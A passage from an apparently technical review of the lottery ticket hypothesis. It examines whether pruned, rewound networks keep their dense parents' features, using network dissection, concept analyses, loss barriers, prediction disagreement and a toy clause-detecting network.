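| Sirikova and Chan | trained weights kept, no retraining | CKA | no second seed | often above 0.8 at 40% sparsity |
| Borobia and colleagues | trained weights kept, no retraining | autoencoder latents | two autoencoders on one model | 52–67% matched in Gemma 3 at 30% sparsity |

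No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared the activations of a dense vision transformer or language model with those of a rewound ticket. The same gap exists for dynamic sparse training, in which a network starts sparse and the training method keeps removing some connections and adding others. The closest study of sparse training is *Layer Freezing & Data Sieving* (2022), which trained ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 at 50%, 80% and 90% sparsity and used CKA to compare each layer during training with its own final state. The layers approached their final representations about as quickly as those of a dense network, but the sparse and dense networks could still have ended up with different features.

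## Human-recognisable concepts in pruned networks

CKA and SVCCA compare whole layers, so they can't show what any part of a layer detects. Researchers can instead label individual units with concepts such as "dog" or "wheel", then check whether each unit keeps its label after pruning and retraining. In the most direct test so far, a little over half of the labelled units in a ResNet-50 kept their concept at 89% sparsity. But it isn't clear how many would have kept it if the dense network had been trained again without pruning.

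### Network dissection

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced a method that scores how well each convolutional unit picks out a concept. It uses Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. The concepts include colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. The method has four steps:

1. Run the network on every image and record the unit's activation at each position.
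2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image, and mark the region M where the activation reaches the threshold.
4. Compare M with L, the pixels that carry a concept's label, using

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

The sums run over the images. IoU (intersection over union) is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Each unit takes the label of its best-scoring concept and counts as interpretable if the score exceeds a cut-off. Bau and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.04, and the main pruning study used 0.05.

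Both cut-offs are low. If a concept covers 1% of the total image area and a unit is active on 0.5% of that total, the unit scores 0.05 when about 14% of its active region falls on the concept. That is about 14 times the overlap expected by chance, but most of the active region is still outside the concept.

The automatic labels are also more reliable in some layers than in others. Human raters accepted 71% of them in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, but only 37% in the first. The raters accepted 91% of human-written labels in the last layer and 82% in the first.

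Unlike CKA, network dissection is sensitive to rotation. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 units in AlexNet, and the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The rotation destroyed no information, and later layers retrained on a rotated layer reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% without the rotation. A ticket that kept its parent's features but rotated them across units would therefore have a CKA of 1 with its parent and still appear to have lost most of its concepts.

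### Interpretable units in a pruned ResNet-50

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) applied the method to three ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds. They used iterative magnitude pruning and rewound the surviving weights to their values from early in training. They chose rewinding over fine-tuning because it gives the pruned network more room to learn new representations. They then examined the 2,048 units in the last group of layers, where they expected to find detectors for objects and scenes.

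They considered whether pruning would leave concepts unaffected until accuracy fell, make them clearer by removing clutter, or obscure them by forcing the network to compress what it had learned. The results supported the first possibility. The number of interpretable units and the number of different concepts both held steady until 16.8% of the weights remained, the last point at which accuracy matched the dense network's. Both then declined gradually. The paper's abstract puts the start of the decline at more than 90% sparsity, but its results put it at about 83%.

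Frankle and Bau broke down the concepts by type for only one network. In that network, the numbers of objects and scenes varied more from round to round than the numbers of simpler concepts, and objects and scenes were more likely to disappear at extreme sparsity.

### The same number of concepts, or the same concepts?

A steady count of interpretable units or concepts is weak evidence that pruned and dense networks learn the same features. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet three more times from new random weights, and each network developed similar numbers of interpretable units and distinct concepts. Similar counts can therefore arise in networks that share no starting weights. A pruned network could also lose its lamp detector and gain a sofa detector without changing the count.

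Frankle and Bau also compared the units one by one. At 89% sparsity, nearly 80% of the units that had been interpretable in the dense network were still interpretable in the ticket, and about 70% of those recognised the same concept. Multiplying the two figures gives the outcome for all the originally interpretable units:

| Outcome at 89% sparsity | Share of originally interpretable units |
|---|---|
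| Same concept | about 56% |
| Different concept | about 24% |
| No longer interpretable | about 20% |

By this point the ticket was about one percentage point less accurate than the dense network. Agreement declined as pruning went on, so the share was probably somewhat higher at the last sparsity where the ticket still matched the dense network's accuracy.

With hundreds of possible labels, 56% is far more than chance would produce if retraining had reshuffled the units. Many features therefore stayed in place, which partly meets level 5 on the scale of sameness. But the ticket may not have learned them again from scratch. In an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, Zhou and colleagues saw object detectors begin to emerge after about 10,000 steps, roughly one pass through the data. One unit detected snowy mountains at step 2,446 of 300,000.

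Frankle and Bau say only that they rewound to an early iteration. If that iteration was as late as epoch 5, which Frankle and colleagues used for ResNet-50, some detectors may already have formed. Pruning might still have damaged those detectors by removing most of their weights.

The most useful missing baseline is a second dense network trained from the same early weights. Dense ResNet-50 is not yet stable at epoch 5, so two such networks might also differ in many units, and pruning may not have caused part of the 44% that changed.

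The nearest available comparison is with networks retrained on a different task. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet's objects and continued training it on scenes. Of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, 139 (54%) kept the same concept. When the training went from scenes to objects, 135 (53%) did. Unlike the ticket, which lost most of its weights, these networks kept all their trained weights but changed task. The similar percentages may be a coincidence, but the results show that units can change labels easily even without pruning.

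However, a unit with a new label hasn't always learned an entirely new feature. When AlexNet switched from recognising objects to recognising scenes, 117 units changed concept, and for 109 of them the new concept resembled the old one in shape, texture, colour or type of object. One unit that had detected white dogs, for example, came to detect waterfalls. Some of the 24% of units that changed concept in the pruned ResNet-50 may also have kept some resemblance to their old concept.

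The cut-off also adds noise, because a unit whose score falls from 0.051 to 0.049 no longer counts as interpretable even though it has hardly changed. But two units labelled "dog" could respond to different breeds, so a shared label can hide a difference in features.

Frankle and Bau did not test reinitialised tickets or random sparse networks. A fair test of those networks would compare which concepts appear anywhere in the layer instead of matching units by position.

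### Concepts that appear before retraining

Masking alone can change which concepts a network's units appear to detect. In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) pruned a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, removing 40% of the remaining weights at each stage and resetting the rest to their original random values. They examined the last group of layers after each reset, before retraining, and found that the number of interpretable units rose as pruning went on. Only the pruned weights differed from their initial values, so the mask must have caused the increase.

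Khan and colleagues labelled units with CLIP-Dissect, which doesn't need pixel labels. It uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to rate how well each word fits each image. It then gives each unit the word whose ratings best match the unit's activations. Khan and colleagues suggest that pruning removes connections that were interfering with simple concepts. They relate this to earlier evidence that magnitude pruning tends to remove weights that training would have pushed towards zero, so applying the mask achieves part of what training would have.

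Most of the new concepts were colours, while the number of texture units fell. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, Khan and colleagues found different concepts in the same layers of a trained dense ResNet-18, with 15 units for dogs, 11 for cars, 10 for cats and only two for colours. The mask therefore did not reproduce the dense network's features, though it may have given retraining a better starting point.

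The experiment also lacks a comparison with a random mask at the same sparsity. A unit that adds up fewer inputs might respond to simpler properties whichever connections remain, in which case a random mask would produce colour units too. After eight stages, the most heavily pruned ticket reached 91.2% accuracy when retrained, compared with 94.3% for the dense network, so its features might differ for that reason alone.

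### Local connections in a fully connected network

A mask's structure is better evidence that the mask carries information about features. In *Sifting out the features by pruning*, Pellegrini and Biroli (2021) trained a fully connected network on ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. Each first-layer unit began connected to all 3,072 input values, one per pixel and colour channel, so the architecture did not encode which pixels were neighbours. In each round, they removed 30% of each hidden layer's remaining weights and rewound the rest to their values at step 1,000 of 100,000.

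Pixels that stayed connected to the same first-layer unit tended to be close together, and this pattern became stronger as pruning went on. With 1% of the weights left, a random mask would give each unit about 31 inputs, but magnitude pruning left a small group of units with many more. Removing those units reduced accuracy fastest. These units' connections formed lines, edges and patches of colour, much like the filters that convolutional networks learn, and similar patterns appeared at different places in the image.

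In Pellegrini and Biroli's control experiments, random masks did not show a pattern of local connections. When they trained the networks on much less data, pruning no longer produced this pattern or improved accuracy. They also sorted the 1,000 ImageNet classes into ten groups, either by meaning or arbitrarily, and pruning produced local connections only when the groups were meaningful. The local structure therefore depends on having a task the network can learn, not on the images alone.

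These results are hard to reconcile with Blakeney and colleagues' conclusion that the mask carries no valuable information about the original network. A first-layer unit connected only to a small patch can't learn a pattern that covers the whole image, even if the ticket is reinitialised. Convolutional networks have local connections by design, so a mask adds less. This may be why Frankle and Carbin's reinitialised tickets clearly beat random masks on the fully connected LeNet but not on convolutional networks.

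However, Pellegrini and Biroli did not match the ticket's trained units with those of the dense network. Pruning also raised accuracy from under 9% to over 12%, so the ticket had learned something that the dense network had not. The local filters may have been present in the dense network beneath many small, noisy weights, or they may have become clear only through repeated pruning and retraining.

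### Concepts behind a prediction

Dissection labels what a unit responds to, whether or not the network relies on it. In *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023) asked which concepts best predict the network's answers. They used a ResNet trained to identify 200 bird species, and removed 10% of the remaining weights per round. At each sparsity, they trained one classifier to detect concepts such as "grey breast" from the network's final representation, and another to predict the species from those concepts. They treated the concepts with the largest weights in the second classifier as the leading ones for a species.

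They list the three leading concepts for ten species at four levels of pruning. Comparing the lists gives the following overlap with the dense network:

| Weights left | Leading concepts shared with the dense network |
|---|---|
| 90% | 19 of 30 |
| 72.9% | 12 of 30 |
| 23% | 6 of 30 |

Pruning appeared to replace most of the concepts, but a third of them had already changed when 90% of the weights remained, and many replacements were closely related to the originals. For Heermann's gull, a grey throat replaced a black upper tail in a list that also included a grey breast and grey underparts. A bird's breast, belly and throat often have the same colour, so the classifier can rely more on one and less on another without predicting much worse. Some lists were also plainly odd. With 72.9% of the weights left, the three leading concepts for the white pelican were all yellow. Repeating the analysis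 on a second dense network would show how much of this instability is unrelated to pruning.

A bigger problem is that accuracy had fallen from 84.8% to 48% with about 28% of the weights left, so the study can't distinguish a change in features from a failure to learn the task. Ghosh and Batmanghelich suggest that the changed concepts may explain the lower accuracy, but the same damage could have caused both. ResNet-50 on ImageNet lost no accuracy at that sparsity in Frankle and Bau's tests, so the bird dataset or the training method may have caused the drop.

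The classifier built on concepts was 75.7% accurate, less than the dense network, but its accuracy fell only to 66% at the same point, while the pruned network's was 48%. The pruned representation therefore still contained information about the birds that the network's output layer did not use well.

Ghosh and Batmanghelich also made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. With about 23% of the weights left, the maps for bird images highlighted the background as well as the bird, though the same accuracy problem makes these maps hard to interpret. On photographs of skin lesions, the leading concepts for malignancy at this sparsity included a typical pigment network, which is not a clinical sign of malignancy.

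### Recent tests at equal accuracy

No study since 2025 seems to have repeated Frankle and Bau's unit-by-unit comparison, but one has examined the concepts in tickets that kept their accuracy. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes, resetting the weights to their original random values after each round of pruning. The dense network reached 84.2% accuracy, and the ticket at 70% sparsity reached 84.0%.

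One study used CRAFT, a method that needs no predefined list of concepts. CRAFT cuts up images that the network assigns to one class and finds recurring patterns in the activations, each of which can involve many units. It then measures how much each pattern affects the prediction. In the dense network, the most important pattern for parachutes was a brightly coloured canopy against a clear sky. The patterns stayed recognisable at 10% and 20% sparsity, but from 30% they increasingly mixed parachutes with water, fabric folds and unrelated textures. At 70%, only the top pattern still clearly included parachutes.

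This suggests that features can change while accuracy holds, and much earlier than the number of interpretable units changed in ResNet-50. But the evidence is thin. Suwal and colleagues judged the patterns by eye, for one class, and did not compare them with a second dense network. CRAFT might also divide the same activations into different patterns if run again. The two studies use different architectures, datasets and rewinding points, so it is not clear that they disagree.

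In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) compared saliency maps with the outlines of objects in two ResNets and two vision transformers. They used learning-rate rewinding, so the networks kept their trained weights. In the ResNets, the maps stayed on the object about as well as before pruning, or better, even as accuracy fell. In the transformers, the results depended on the type of map, and some got worse.

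A map can keep highlighting the object even when the feature changes. In one example from Cassano and colleagues, a ResNet-50 first misclassified a tench as a sturgeon, another fish. As pruning increased, it classified the tench as a chameleon and then as a Komodo dragon, and the maps increasingly emphasised the tench's scales and the net around it.

### What concept labels miss

Network dissection can find only concepts labelled in its dataset, Broden. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit may therefore score badly even if it detects something people would easily recognise. Units that detect very common concepts also score low. Each unit's marked region covers about 0.5% of the image area, so its overlap with a colour that fills more than 10% of the area can hardly exceed 0.05, even if the unit responds to nothing else. These limitations affect the dense network and the ticket alike,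 but they leave some features out of the comparison.

More seriously, dissection can miss features that are spread over several units. Zhou and colleagues expected networks to store some concepts this way, and superposition makes it likely. If one unit detects a feature in the dense network but the ticket spreads it over five, dissection might count the feature as lost. It might miss the feature in both networks if both spread it out.

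*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats weighted combinations of neurons as units, along with single neurons and channels. Researchers could score these combinations against the same labelled images to also compare tickets and dense networks on features that no single unit detects.

Sparse autoencoders also avoid the list of labels, but matching features doesn't show whether a network uses them. Borobia and colleagues compared dense and pruned language models, then removed individual latents from the dense model's activations and measured the change in its predictions. Removing the 100 latents with the closest matches in the pruned model changed the predictions no more than removing the 100 with the poorest matches. Frankle and Bau did not run a similar test, so the 56% of units that kept their concept may not include the ones that mattered most to the dense network's answers.

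## Whether retraining returns to the same solution

Activation scores and concept labels depend on which layer and measure a researcher chooses. Two other tests avoid this choice by comparing whole networks. One counts how often two networks give different answers, and the other checks whether their weights lie in the same region of low error. Both suggest that a winning ticket largely relearns the pruned network it came from, while a reinitialised ticket usually finds a different solution. But these tests usually compare the ticket with the pruned network rather than the dense one, and two networks in the same region can still rely on different features.

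### Disagreement and loss barriers

Output disagreement is the share of test inputs for which two networks predict different classes, and it tends to be higher when the networks are less accurate. A related test is to average the predictions of several networks. This ensemble is only slightly more accurate than its members if they all make the same mistakes, so a small gain suggests that the members learned nearly the same function.

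The second test uses the straight line between two networks' weights, θ₁ and θ₂, as in the stability test of Frankle and colleagues. Adnan and colleagues define the loss barrier as the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

L((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) − [(1 − α)L(θ₁) + αL(θ₂)]

where L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The part in square brackets is what the loss would be if it changed evenly from one end of the line to the other. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero, and researchers then say that they lie in the same basin.

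Linear interpolation pairs weights by position, so two networks with the same units in a different order will usually have a high loss barrier between them. This is a minor problem for a winning ticket, whose units mostly start in the right positions, but a serious one for a reinitialised ticket.

### Tickets and the pruning solution

In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) investigated why tickets train so much better than other sparse networks. They first found that tickets do not have stronger gradients, the values used to update each weight. They then compared tickets with the pruning solution.

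The experiments used LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST at 95% sparsity and ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 80%. Weights were removed gradually during a single training run, instead of in rounds with rewinding after each one. In ResNet-50, pruning ran from step 5,000 to step 8,000 of 32,000, and the remaining weights trained until the end. The network at the end of this run is the pruning solution. Because it was sparse for most of its training, the experiments can't show whether a ticket resembles a fully trained dense network.

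Evci and colleagues created the tickets by resetting the surviving weights of LeNet5 to their random starting values and those of ResNet-50 to their values at step 2,000, about the sixth epoch. They trained reinitialised tickets as a control and repeated each experiment five times.

The LeNet5 tickets started closer to the pruning solution than the reinitialised tickets, at a straight-line distance of 13.6 compared with 17.5. After training, they were less than a third as far from it as the reinitialised tickets were. In ResNet-50, the final distances were 39 for tickets and 216 for reinitialised tickets.

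The loss along the line to the pruning solution showed the same contrast in both networks, with a barrier for the reinitialised tickets but none for the winning tickets. A fully connected MNIST network at 98% sparsity gave similar curves. Evci and colleagues concluded that a ticket's starting weights already lie in the pruning solution's basin of attraction, the region from which training leads to that solution. LeNet5 is the clearest case because its tickets started from fully random weights and so could not have inherited trained features through them.

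The table shows how often the networks gave different answers. The pruning solutions themselves were 98.5% accurate for LeNet5 and 75.6% for ResNet-50.

| Network | Accuracy | Disagreement with the pruning solution | Disagreement with each other | Accuracy gained by an ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, winning tickets | 98.5% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.06 points |
| LeNet5, reinitialised tickets | 97.0% | 2.8% | 3.2% | 0.96 points |
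| LeNet5, pruned from other seeds | 98.3% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 0.77 points |
| ResNet-50, winning tickets | 75.7% | 9.4% | 8.9% | 0.54 points |
| ResNet-50, reinitialised tickets | 71.2% | 20.3% | 20.4% | 2.89 points |
| ResNet-50, pruned from other seeds | 75.7% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 2.15 points |

The networks pruned from other seeds provide a baseline that most of the activation studies lacked. A ResNet-50 ticket disagreed with its own pruning solution on 9.4% of images, while an equally accurate network pruned from another seed disagreed on 16.2%. The ticket therefore recovered much of what distinguished its pruning solution from those of other seeds.

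Evci and colleagues call the ticket and pruning solutions almost identical. This describes LeNet5 better than ResNet-50, where their predictions differed for nearly one image in ten. However, ResNet-50 tickets trained from the same starting weights differed from each other almost as often, on 8.9% of images, so most of the difference between a ticket and its pruning solution may come from the ordinary randomness of training. On LeNet5, networks that restarted training from the pruning solution itself made different predictions from it on 0.8% of images, only slightly less often than the tickets did.

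Reinitialised tickets had the same mask as the pruning solution, but their predictions differed from its predictions more often than the predictions of networks pruned from other seeds did, even though those networks had different masks. The tickets' lower accuracy may explain this, but these results give no evidence that the mask alone made their predictions more like the pruning solution's. This agrees with Blakeney and colleagues' finding that reinitialised tickets resembled the dense network no more than random sparse networks did.

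Sharing starting weights did not make networks agree closely either. The reinitialised LeNet5 networks in the table all started from one set of random weights and disagreed on 3.2% of images, compared with 3.5% when each had its own. Tickets agree so closely because the mask and the starting weights come from the same training run. Evci and colleagues suggest that this is also why a ticket can still work after some changes to its starting weights, such as keeping only their signs, but not after others, such as shuffling them. A change is harmless as long as the weights stay in the same basin.

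Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, tested this explanation on common image tasks and largely supported it. They found that tickets retrain to the same regions, though not necessarily to the same basin. With a more stable training method, they could also rewind large networks to their random starting weights. Evci and colleagues report that Maene and colleagues also found that tickets failed to reach good solutions if training pushed them away from the pruning solution. This is stronger evidence than distance or disagreement, because it suggests that tickets succeed by returning to the pruning solution.

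### What the mask encodes

Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked what information a mask carries from the end of training back to the ticket's starting point. They used iterative magnitude pruning with rewinding on ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10), ResNet-18 (CIFAR-100) and ResNet-50 (ImageNet), and measured the error barrier between the trained networks from successive rounds. They counted two networks as connected if the barrier was smaller than the normal variation in error between training runs.

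At higher sparsities, successive networks were connected when both matched the dense network's accuracy, but not when accuracy fell. If the weights were rewound too far, the networks were neither accurate nor connected.

Paul and colleagues explain this geometrically. The weight settings a mask allows form a flat slice through the space of possible weights. A good mask selects a slice that passes through the low-error region around the previous round's solution. In early rounds, the network is still in this region just after pruning. In later rounds, pruning pushes it out, but retraining from the rewound weights brings it back. Eventually the slice seems to miss the region, and retraining ends elsewhere, with higher error.

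The slice may contain other solutions, so Paul and colleagues also asked why training returns to this one. They moved the rewound weights in a random direction, by the same distance as pruning would have moved them, and trained the network again. Whenever pruning had produced an accurate ticket, the randomly moved network also returned to the same region. The rewound weights therefore do much to determine which region training returns to, while the mask keeps that region reachable. A reinitialised ticket has the same slice but lacks the weights that lead to that part of it.

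This also explains why pruning has to proceed in small steps. Suppose that pruning moves the weights a distance R, and that the network can move a distance rᵢ in direction i before its error exceeds a set tolerance. If the low-error region is shaped like a bowl and the slice is random, the share of weights that can go in one round is at most about

the average of rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²) over all directions

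Pruning can remove half of the weights if every rᵢ equals R, but only 20% if R is twice as large as every rᵢ. Paul and colleagues found that this limit predicted the results of random pruning well. Magnitude pruning could remove slightly more weights because small weights tend to lie in flat directions, along which error changes little. It therefore tends to remove weights that the network can lose without much extra error, but it may still remove a feature if another feature can do the same job.

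### Is the dense network in the same basin?

The connection between successive tickets doesn't always extend to the dense network. Paul and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet they found a small barrier between the dense network and the sparser ones. This barrier was already present after the first round of pruning, when 80% of the weights remained.

This barrier is weak evidence that pruning changed the features. The dense network was not yet stable at the rewind step, so a second dense run could also have ended in a different basin. A network with 80% of its weights also has many good solutions and need not return to the original one. The barrier between the dense network and the first ticket was much smaller than that between the dense network and a network retrained after a random change of the same size.

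Small changes can also build up over many rounds. On ImageNet, each accurate ticket was connected to the next, but there was a barrier between the first and the last. Evci and colleagues define a basin as a set of points in which each is connected to at least one other, so the first and last tickets could share a basin without being connected to each other. This loose definition may partly explain why conclusions differ on whether tickets stay in the same basin.

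Adnan and colleagues argue that the dense network and its tickets do share a basin once a problem with averaging is corrected. Averaging two networks often produces one whose activations vary less than those of either original, which raises its loss. The REPAIR method rescales the hidden units to restore the variation. After this correction, the barrier between a dense network and its tickets stayed low up to 90% sparsity.

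The two studies may disagree less than they seem. Adnan and colleagues illustrate the shared basin with a widened ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and Paul and colleagues also found a connection to the dense network on that dataset. The corrected test is also easier to pass, because it rescales the networks along the line, so they are no longer plain averages of the two networks at its ends.

Late rewinding may also account for part of the connection. In Paul and colleagues' experiments, accurate ResNet-50 tickets started from step 5,000 of 15,970, almost a third of the way through dense training. The ResNet-20 tickets started from step 2,000 of 62,400, only 3% of the way through.

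### Different tickets from one network

A ticket may return to the solution it was pruned from even though the dense network could have produced many others. Grosse and Backes found that masks from the same starting weights overlapped barely more than expected by chance. In small networks with half of the weights removed, about 7% to 10% of each mask's weights appeared in all five masks from the same start. By the third round of pruning, this share had fallen to zero, which matched their estimate for chance.

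Different masks could still produce the same network with its units in another order, so Grosse and Backes also compared the tickets' outputs. They found that no two tickets gave exactly the same outputs and concluded that the tickets were different networks.

This rules out only exact copies. Evci and colleagues' ResNet-50 tickets had the same mask and starting weights but still disagreed on 8.9% of images, so some difference in outputs is normal even between runs of one ticket. A better test would first match the units of two tickets and then compare their masks and activations. Grosse and Backes also compared tickets from the same starting weights with tickets from different ones, but they call the results distances in the text and CKA scores in the figure's caption. CKA scores rise with similarity, while distances fall, so it is unclear which tickets were more alike.

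The low overlap between masks is compatible with Evci and colleagues' result. Grosse and Backes let the order of the training examples vary before fixing each mask, and dense training from random weights can then lead to different solutions. Evci and colleagues started with one finished mask and examined where training with it led. A dense network can therefore have many possible pruning solutions, even though a ticket made from one of them tends to return to it.

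### Moving a mask to a new start

Adnan and colleagues rearranged one dense network's mask to suit a second, and their results also show how much the starting weights matter. The table gives test accuracy at 90% sparsity. The tickets started from the first network's weights, and the networks with the unchanged or rearranged mask started from the second's.

| Network and data | Starting weights | Unchanged mask | Rearranged mask | Original ticket |
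|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | random | 88.5% | 88.6% | 89.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | epoch 25 of 200 | 88.8% | 90.0% | 91.4% |
| ResNet-20, 16 times wider, CIFAR-10 | random | 95.4% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| ResNet-20, 16 times wider, CIFAR-10 | epoch 25 of 200 | 95.7% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 25 of 80 | 64.8% | 66.4% | 70.7% |

Only the rows with random starting weights are strict tests of reinitialised tickets, and in those rows rearranging the mask made almost no difference. It helped more when the second network had already trained for a while. This fits Paul and colleagues' account, in which a mask is useful only if the starting weights already lead towards a region that the mask's slice passes through. The rearranged mask also came close to the original ticket's accuracy in wide networks, where units are easier to match. On ImageNet, where the matching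 was less accurate, it closed only about a quarter of the gap.

Adnan and colleagues also measured how much the resulting networks differed from one another. These results are for ResNet-20 at four times its normal width, trained on CIFAR-100 at 90% sparsity.

| Five networks with | Average accuracy | Ensemble accuracy | Disagreement with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| the original mask and weights | 75.4% | 76.0% | 11.7% |
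| the rearranged mask | 72.5% | 77.9% | 27.8% |
| the unchanged mask | 71.1% | 76.2% | 29.0% |
| masks pruned from five seeds | 74.5% | 79.3% | 25.9% |

Networks with a rearranged mask disagreed with each other about as often as networks pruned independently. Networks with unchanged masks disagreed even more, but they were also the least accurate, so some of that disagreement probably comes from their extra mistakes. The ensembles show more clearly that the networks with rearranged masks learned different functions, since averaging five of them raised accuracy by 5.4 points, compared with 0.6 for the tickets.

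This suggests that a mask can help a network with different starting weights without making it reproduce the original network's answers. Adnan and colleagues report how much networks of the same kind disagree with each other, but not how much a network with a rearranged mask disagrees with the dense network its mask came from, or with the one its starting weights came from. Those comparisons would bear most directly on whether the networks learn the same features.

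Two networks can also have a low barrier between them and still give different answers. Evci and colleagues' ResNet-50 tickets were linearly connected to a pruning solution but disagreed with it on 9.4% of images. Adnan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results are less direct evidence because they come from networks of different widths. In the widened ResNet-20, they found only a small barrier between the original ticket and a network with a rearranged mask after matching the units. At the normal width, networks with rearranged masks disagreed with each other on 10.7% of images.

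### From the same basin to the same features

A ticket may preserve a shared basin. Bebchuk and Shavit argue that the hidden representations of ordinary networks are usually too opaque to establish what a ticket preserves. Small examples show why the loss along a line between two solutions cannot establish this either.

Suppose a network has to detect cars, and every car in the data has a visible wheel and a visible window, while no other image has either. Its output is

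y = w₁ × wheel + w₂ × window

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. One network has weights (1, 0) and looks only for wheels. Another has weights (0, 1) and looks only for windows. Every network on the line between them has weights (1 − α, α), which also give the right answer for every image. The barrier is zero and the two networks never disagree on the data, although they depend on different features. An image with a wheel but no window would reveal the difference, because the first network would output 1 and the second 0.

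Pruning could produce such a change. If the dense network has weights (0.8, 0.2), magnitude pruning removes the smaller one, and retraining raises the other to 1. The sparse network is as accurate as the dense one and lies in the same basin, but it no longer uses windows. Something similar may have happened in Movva and Zhao's translation network, which lost information about sentence structure before its translations got worse.

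A stricter test would check the activations at each layer along the line. If two networks compute the same features in the same units, the averaged network's activations should be close to the mean of the two networks' activations. But the wheel and window networks pass this test too, because their output is a weighted sum. To find out which features a network uses, researchers have to change the features separately, for example by editing the windows out of photographs of cars. Evci and colleagues and Paul and colleagues measured loss and error only on ordinary images, where features like these seldom appear apart.

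A barrier can also separate two networks with the same features, so it doesn't prove that their features differ. Network A from the earlier example stores four features in two units, which compute x₁ − x₂ and x₃ − x₄. Reversing the signs of all the first unit's weights gives a network with the same outputs. Halfway between the two networks, however, the first unit's weights are all zero, so features 1 and 2 are lost. The squared error, averaged over the four features, rises from 0 to 0.5. Halfway between A and network B, which pairs the features differently, the error is only 0.25.

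A's mask allows four solutions, and three of them differ from A only in such signs. A reinitialised ticket could therefore learn the same features as A, in the same arrangement, and still be separated from A by a barrier, so the barriers that Evci and colleagues found for reinitialised tickets are weak evidence that the features differ. The tickets' higher disagreement with the pruning solution is more informative because reversing signs or reordering units does not affect it, but it also reflects the tickets' lower accuracy.

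The lack of a barrier and the low disagreement make it likely that winning tickets relearn many features, but they can't show which ones. Neither measure covers the step from the dense network to the pruning solution, where a feature can disappear before the ticket begins to train. A ticket that faithfully relearns the pruning solution would then lack that feature too.

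## Small networks whose features are known

Bebchuk and Shavit built a toy network that performs a simple logical task, and researchers can read its features directly to see which ones pruning removes. In the main comparison, pruning alone changed more than a third of the dense network's feature patterns, and pruned networks retrained from their random starting weights had 53% of those patterns in the same units. Networks that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, offer a second test because researchers have worked out much of the algorithm they learn. Nobody seems to have checked whether a pruned network retrained from its starting weights learns the same version of that algorithm as the dense network.

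### A network that detects clauses

The input is a list of variables, each either on (1) or off (0). The network has to answer yes if every variable in at least one group of four is on. Each group is called a clause, and with two clauses the formula might be

(x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈)

The network first mixes the variables together, then passes them through one hidden layer:

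x′ = C₀x

z = W₂ ReLU(W₁x′ + b₁) + b₂

The mixing matrix C₀ stands in for the earlier layers of a deeper network. It is square and can be fixed or learned. Pruning applies only to W₁, and every hidden unit keeps the same fraction of its weights.

W₁ looks like noise even after training because it acts on the mixed variables. The product C₁ = W₁C₀ undoes the mixing. It has a row for each hidden unit and a column for each original variable, so the four columns for a clause's variables show how strongly each unit responds to them. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) introduced this method.

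Two weight patterns dominate C₁ after training. Units that push the answer towards yes tend to have four positive weights for a clause, a code that Bebchuk and Shavit call 4P. With weights of 1 and a bias of −3, such a unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3), which is 1 when the whole clause is on and 0 otherwise. Units that push towards no tend to have one positive and three negative weights, a code called 3N1P. With weights (1, −1, −1, −1) and no bias, such a unit is active when x₁ is on and the other three are off, but not when the whole clause is on, so it counts against an input that contains only part of the clause.

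### The distance to a code

A location is one unit paired with one clause, and its four entries in C₁ form a vector u. Its distance to a code is the number of entries that have the wrong sign or are too weak:

d(u, T) = min over t in T of the number of entries r with tᵣuᵣ < τ

T is the set of sign patterns that count as the code, and τ is the smallest weight that counts. The code 4P has one pattern, and 3N1P has four because any of the four variables can be the positive one.

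If u = (0.6, −0.2, 0.5, 0.4) and τ = 0.1, only the second entry is wrong for 4P, so the distance to 4P is 1. The 3N1P pattern (+, −, −, −) fits the first two entries but not the last two, and no other 3N1P pattern fits more entries, so the distance to 3N1P is 2. If training raised the second entry to 0.05, it would be positive but still below τ, so the distance to 4P would remain 1. At 0.15, the location would be an exact 4P code.

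Small distances are common by chance. If the signs were random and the threshold close to zero, about 31% of locations would be within one error of 4P and about 69% within one error of 3N1P. A count of such "near-codes" therefore means little without a comparison network.

### One ticket from start to finish

Bebchuk and Shavit follow one network through pruning, rewinding and retraining, keeping the 25% of its first-layer weights that were largest after dense training.

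| State of the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dense, after training | 97.8% |
| Mask applied to the trained weights | 72.5% |
| Mask applied to the starting weights, before retraining | 85.6% |
| Ticket after retraining | 96.3% |

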